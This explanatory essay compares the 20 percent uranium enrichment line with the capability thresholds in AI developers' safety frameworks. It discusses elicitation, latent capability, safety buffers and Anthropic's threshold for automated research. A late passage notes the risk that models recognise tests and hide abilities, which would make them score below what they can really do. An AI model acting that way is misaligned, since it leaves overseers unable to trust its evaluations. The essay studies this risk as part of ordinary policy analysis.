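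Each HALEU contract raises the cost of lowering the enrichment limit, because a developer would have to redesign its reactor and an enrichment company would lose orders it had built a plant to fill. In 2024 Kemp and colleagues said a review was urgent because companies needed to know the security risks early, to avoid designing reactors that could be a source of weapon material. Investors would presumably rather hear about a new limit before they build, even though opponents could argue that talk of an unproven risk unsettles them.

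### Which facts would settle it

The most important unknowns are how hard it would be to build a weapon from HALEU and how much material it would take at each enrichment level. Experts at the weapons laboratories can probably answer this far better than anyone outside. Hruby wrote that NNSA and its laboratories have regularly evaluated the risks of HALEU, but that the reports are largely classified. Parts of the record behind the American security rules are also classified, so outsiders can't check why regulators settled on 20 percent after Los Alamos had pointed to 10 percent.

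Governments have good reasons to keep weapon details secret, but an unclassified summary could still give a conclusion without the method, such as an enrichment below which the laboratories consider a weapon impractical in any quantity. Governments have released this kind of conclusion before, including the once-secret sentence from Los Alamos about uranium at 10 percent.

The chemical form of the fuel also matters. To make a weapon, a thief or a government would first have to recover the uranium, which is likely to be harder from coated TRISO particles than from metal. Hruby listed fuel form among the important factors in assessing the risk, along with reactor type, enrichment and quantity, and mentioned a recent Los Alamos experiment with TRISO fuel. If a laboratory found that one fuel was nearly useless for weapons, that could justify a higher limit for it than for other fuels.

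Other missing facts are not secret. Engineers could redesign a sample of the proposed reactors for 12 percent fuel and publish how the change affects their size and cost. The NRC could publish the cost of HEU-level security at a microreactor and at a large plant. The Department of Energy could finish its legally required report to Congress on the availability of HALEU, which GAO was still requesting in August 2026.

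## What the line suggests about capability thresholds for AI

Regulators who write rules for HALEU have to decide how to treat material just under the 20 percent line. The companies that build the most advanced AI models have a similar problem with thresholds they set themselves. They have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability, such as the ability to give a novice significant help with making a biological weapon.

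*FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes capability thresholds as points at which a model may pose an unacceptable risk unless its developer adds safeguards. The forum thinks thresholds based on the risk itself could guide decisions more directly, but developers lack the historical data to estimate that risk. They therefore use capability as a stand-in for danger, much as governments use enrichment.

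The 20 percent line is a weak limit on a state with centrifuges because the state can do most of the enrichment work for a weapon while staying below it. A capability threshold for AI could fail in the same way. A developer might release a model that tested below the threshold, and someone else might then improve it past the threshold with little effort. In both cases the measured quantity is below the limit, but the holder has latent capability, meaning it could exceed the limit with little further work.

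People often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison between AI capability thresholds and the 20 percent line. The closest is probably a diagram in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It shows each person or group part of the way up a ladder towards causing harm. AI supplies some of the missing rungs, and the rungs still missing show how far they have left to go. A model may explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so the risk is different when a novice uses it than when a state that already has an enrichment plant does.

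### How much a finished model can improve

Developers spend heavily on training, in which a model learns from data using a great deal of computing power. Afterwards, developers or anyone else with enough access can make the model more useful without repeating that work. They can write better instructions, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, or build software, called scaffolding, that guides it through a long task. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further for a short period. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation.

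Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and estimated how much extra computing power in training would have produced the same improvement as each one. For most of the techniques, the answer was more than a fivefold increase, and for some it was more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

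Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, and fine-tuning it with 1 more unit raises its test score to that of a model trained with 500. About 99 percent of the compute was used before the fine-tuning, when a test would still have shown the lower score. Uranium enriched to 20 percent is in a similar position, because 90 percent of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade is already done.

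The example is more precise than the evidence behind it. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Different techniques helped with different tasks, and the fivefold gain and the 1 percent cost may come from different techniques. Their survey is also three years old. Developers now build many of these methods into a model before release, so outsiders may have less to add.

In 2025 OpenAI tried to measure the gap directly before releasing gpt-oss, a model with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who can download them can train the model further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger version as an attacker might, making it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it to use web browsing for biology and on hacking exercises for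 cybersecurity. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level in both areas.

So latent capability is not always large enough to matter. OpenAI's researchers were also better equipped than almost any attacker, which makes their result more reassuring. But the result shows only the best one team could do with the methods of 2025. OpenAI can't recall the weights, and people who have them can try again with later methods.

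Having a model's weights makes roughly the same difference as having centrifuges does for uranium. Someone who uses a closed model over the internet can change the instructions and attach tools, but the developer controls any further training and can cut the user off. Someone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further, and the developer can't stop them. The two could therefore start from the same test score but need very different amounts of work to reach a dangerous capability.

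A model's score can change when only the test conditions change. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test. If a safeguard had been required at 80 percent, only the score on the adapted setup would have triggered it.

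ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, and some of the higher score may come from the adapted setup rather than the model. For ranking companies' models, the standard score is arguably fairer, because every model faces the same conditions. But for a safety threshold, the higher score is the relevant one, because people who want to misuse a model will use whichever setup works best. Even that score is only the best anyone has found so far.

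When a model gets a perfect score on a test, the test can't show how much harder the questions could get before the model failed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Safety margins in the companies' frameworks

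The developers know about this gap. In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic planned to use 1 percent of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer between the point where its tests raised an alarm and the point where a model became dangerous. It measured the buffer in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a single typical improvement discovered after the test would use up most of a sixfold buffer, and that some improvements would exceed it.

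Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic replaced the numbers with a general duty to match the effort expected of potential adversaries and to estimate informally what further research would add. It also let improvements accumulate for six months instead of three before a full reassessment, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. These reasons are sensible, but outsiders lost two figures they could have held the company to.

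Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind, comes closest to measuring how far a model is from a critical capability level. It sets an "alert threshold" for each level, which should trigger an alert if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The IAEA applied similar logic when it based its inspection goals on how long a state would need to convert material for a weapon. In April 2026 Google also added lower "tracked" levels in some areas, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

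Google doesn't say how large its safety buffer is. If a model triggers an alert but still seems far from the critical level, Google may change the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but it could also let the threshold rise as models improve, much as the American cap on exported uranium rose in 1958. Nobody outside the company has a figure for comparison.

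OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" levels in three areas of capability. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. In May, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to meet new laws, it still described this framework as the foundation of its approach.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
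|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for capability still out of sight | Counts expected progress in AI research; no numerical buffer | Alert thresholds, with a buffer of unstated size | Treats test results as a lower bound; no numerical buffer |
| When it reassesses | Every 3 to 6 months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and after material gains | Before it releases a frontier model, and after significant changes |
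| Elicitation effort it assumes | No stated standard | Others may try much harder than Google, except in AI research | The high end of what attackers could manage |

Google makes its exception for AI research because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into that work than it does. It can therefore look at how much AI has sped up its own researchers, as well as at test scores. For misuse, it assumes that attackers may put far more effort into getting results from a model than Google puts into assessing it. The 20 percent line does not distinguish between holders in this way.

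A developer can also act before it has proof that a model crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reported that both models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, because the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access. The institute still thought the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating. If OpenAI had waited for such a demonstration, it would have acted months later.

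### A threshold met by forecast

The clearest attempt to measure the remaining distance is Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model would meet it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if Anthropic "observe[d] or expect[ed]" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

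Doubling the rate of progress squares a year's gain, because progress multiplies from year to year. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling its researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain about this. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on anything the company had observed in current models. The uranium equivalent would be reclassifying a 5 percent stock because its owner was installing centrifuges,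 which the 20 percent line has never allowed.

Anthropic had a good reason to include expectations. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that caused it is over, and the company admitted in the same filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Google's nearest equivalent level is reached only once a model has been used to speed up AI development and progress has substantially accelerated as a result, so any earlier warning has to come from Google's alert threshold.

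A forecast is much harder to check than a measurement. In August Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

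An acceleration of 1.97 is about as close to 2 as 19.75 percent fuel is to 20 percent, but nobody can measure the pace of AI progress as precisely as a fuel maker can measure enrichment to stay just under the limit on purpose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes evidence with several plausible readings and researchers on both sides who were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public knows that Anthropic considers the threshold met but can't see the forecasts for future models behind that decision, because METR could not publish them.

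### Where uranium is a poor guide

Enrichment is a single number, and two competent laboratories will get nearly the same result from the same sample. AI capability has many dimensions, and a model's skill at finding software flaws doesn't reliably predict its skill at planning an experiment. Anthropic has separate thresholds for weapons, for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research, and it describes them mostly in words. One applies to models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. Experts could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a model meets that description.

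Once an operator has chosen how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails, physics determines how much work remains after 20 percent enrichment. Better centrifuges make that work cheaper but don't reduce the amount. Nobody has a formula for how much more work an AI model needs to reach a given capability.

The price of reaching a given AI capability also falls over time. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 1.9 in three months and 3.6 in six, the shortest and longest gaps between Anthropic's risk reports. Something that only a well-funded group could afford at the time of one report may be affordable for many more people by the next. Some prices have fallen faster, such as the cost of scoring 75 percent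 on a PhD-level science test, which dropped from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

Critical mass changes smoothly with enrichment, so a policymaker who knows it at 19 percent can estimate it at 21. AI test results, by contrast, sometimes jump. The best models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026, and eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The company's old sixfold buffer would have given little protection against such a change.

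The same list includes models that recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and models with stronger hidden abilities than it believes. An enrichment plant's operator may try to fool an inspector, but uranium's enrichment level doesn't change when it is tested. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could score well below what it can do, even after a serious effort at elicitation.

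The comparison is also weaker because models can be copied. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a state that ships its stock abroad no longer has it. But anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, so the combined caps of the 2015 Iran agreement have no obvious counterpart, except perhaps limits on the computing power needed to run or train models. Elicitation methods also spread by copying. When someone publishes better scaffolding, many existing models may become more capable at once, including those whose developers finished testing them long before.

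Most of these differences make latent capability a more serious problem for AI than for uranium, and harder to calculate. One difference favours AI developers, who keep control of a closed model after release. If a threshold turns out to have been too high, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model, whereas a country that exports reactor fuel has far less chance of getting it back.

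### What simple lines are good for

A single fixed number may still be a useful threshold for AI. The 20 percent line has lasted for seven decades partly because it is easy to check and hard to dispute. Iran and Western governments disagreed for years about what Iran's uranium was for, but they did not have to debate whether uranium enriched to 60 percent was above the line.

Anthropic's research threshold has been much less stable than the 20 percent line. The company revised it in April 2026 and again in July, when it noted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision addressed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research while something else slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. The reasoning is defensible, but it shows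 how much depends on the company's judgement about itself. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had corrected the threshold or weakened its commitment.

The consequences of crossing a threshold can also change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. A clear line wouldn't remove the pressure to continue, but it would make it easier to see when a company had given in to it.

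Simple lines encourage designs that fall just below them, as the many reactor designs at 19.75 percent show. Training-compute thresholds, which apply extra rules to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, would have the same weakness. Developers could stop just short of the threshold, then improve the model after training with little added computation. Still, a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, and a regulator can check it without deciding what "significantly help" means.

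A rough number like that is more useful for choosing which models need a closer look than for judging which are safe. The IAEA already uses enrichment somewhat in this way, keeping the 20 percent line in its accounts while planning inspections around what each state could do next. For AI, crossing a simple threshold could trigger outside testing well before a company's own experts had to decide whether a model was dangerous. Similarly, Anthropic says in its current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.
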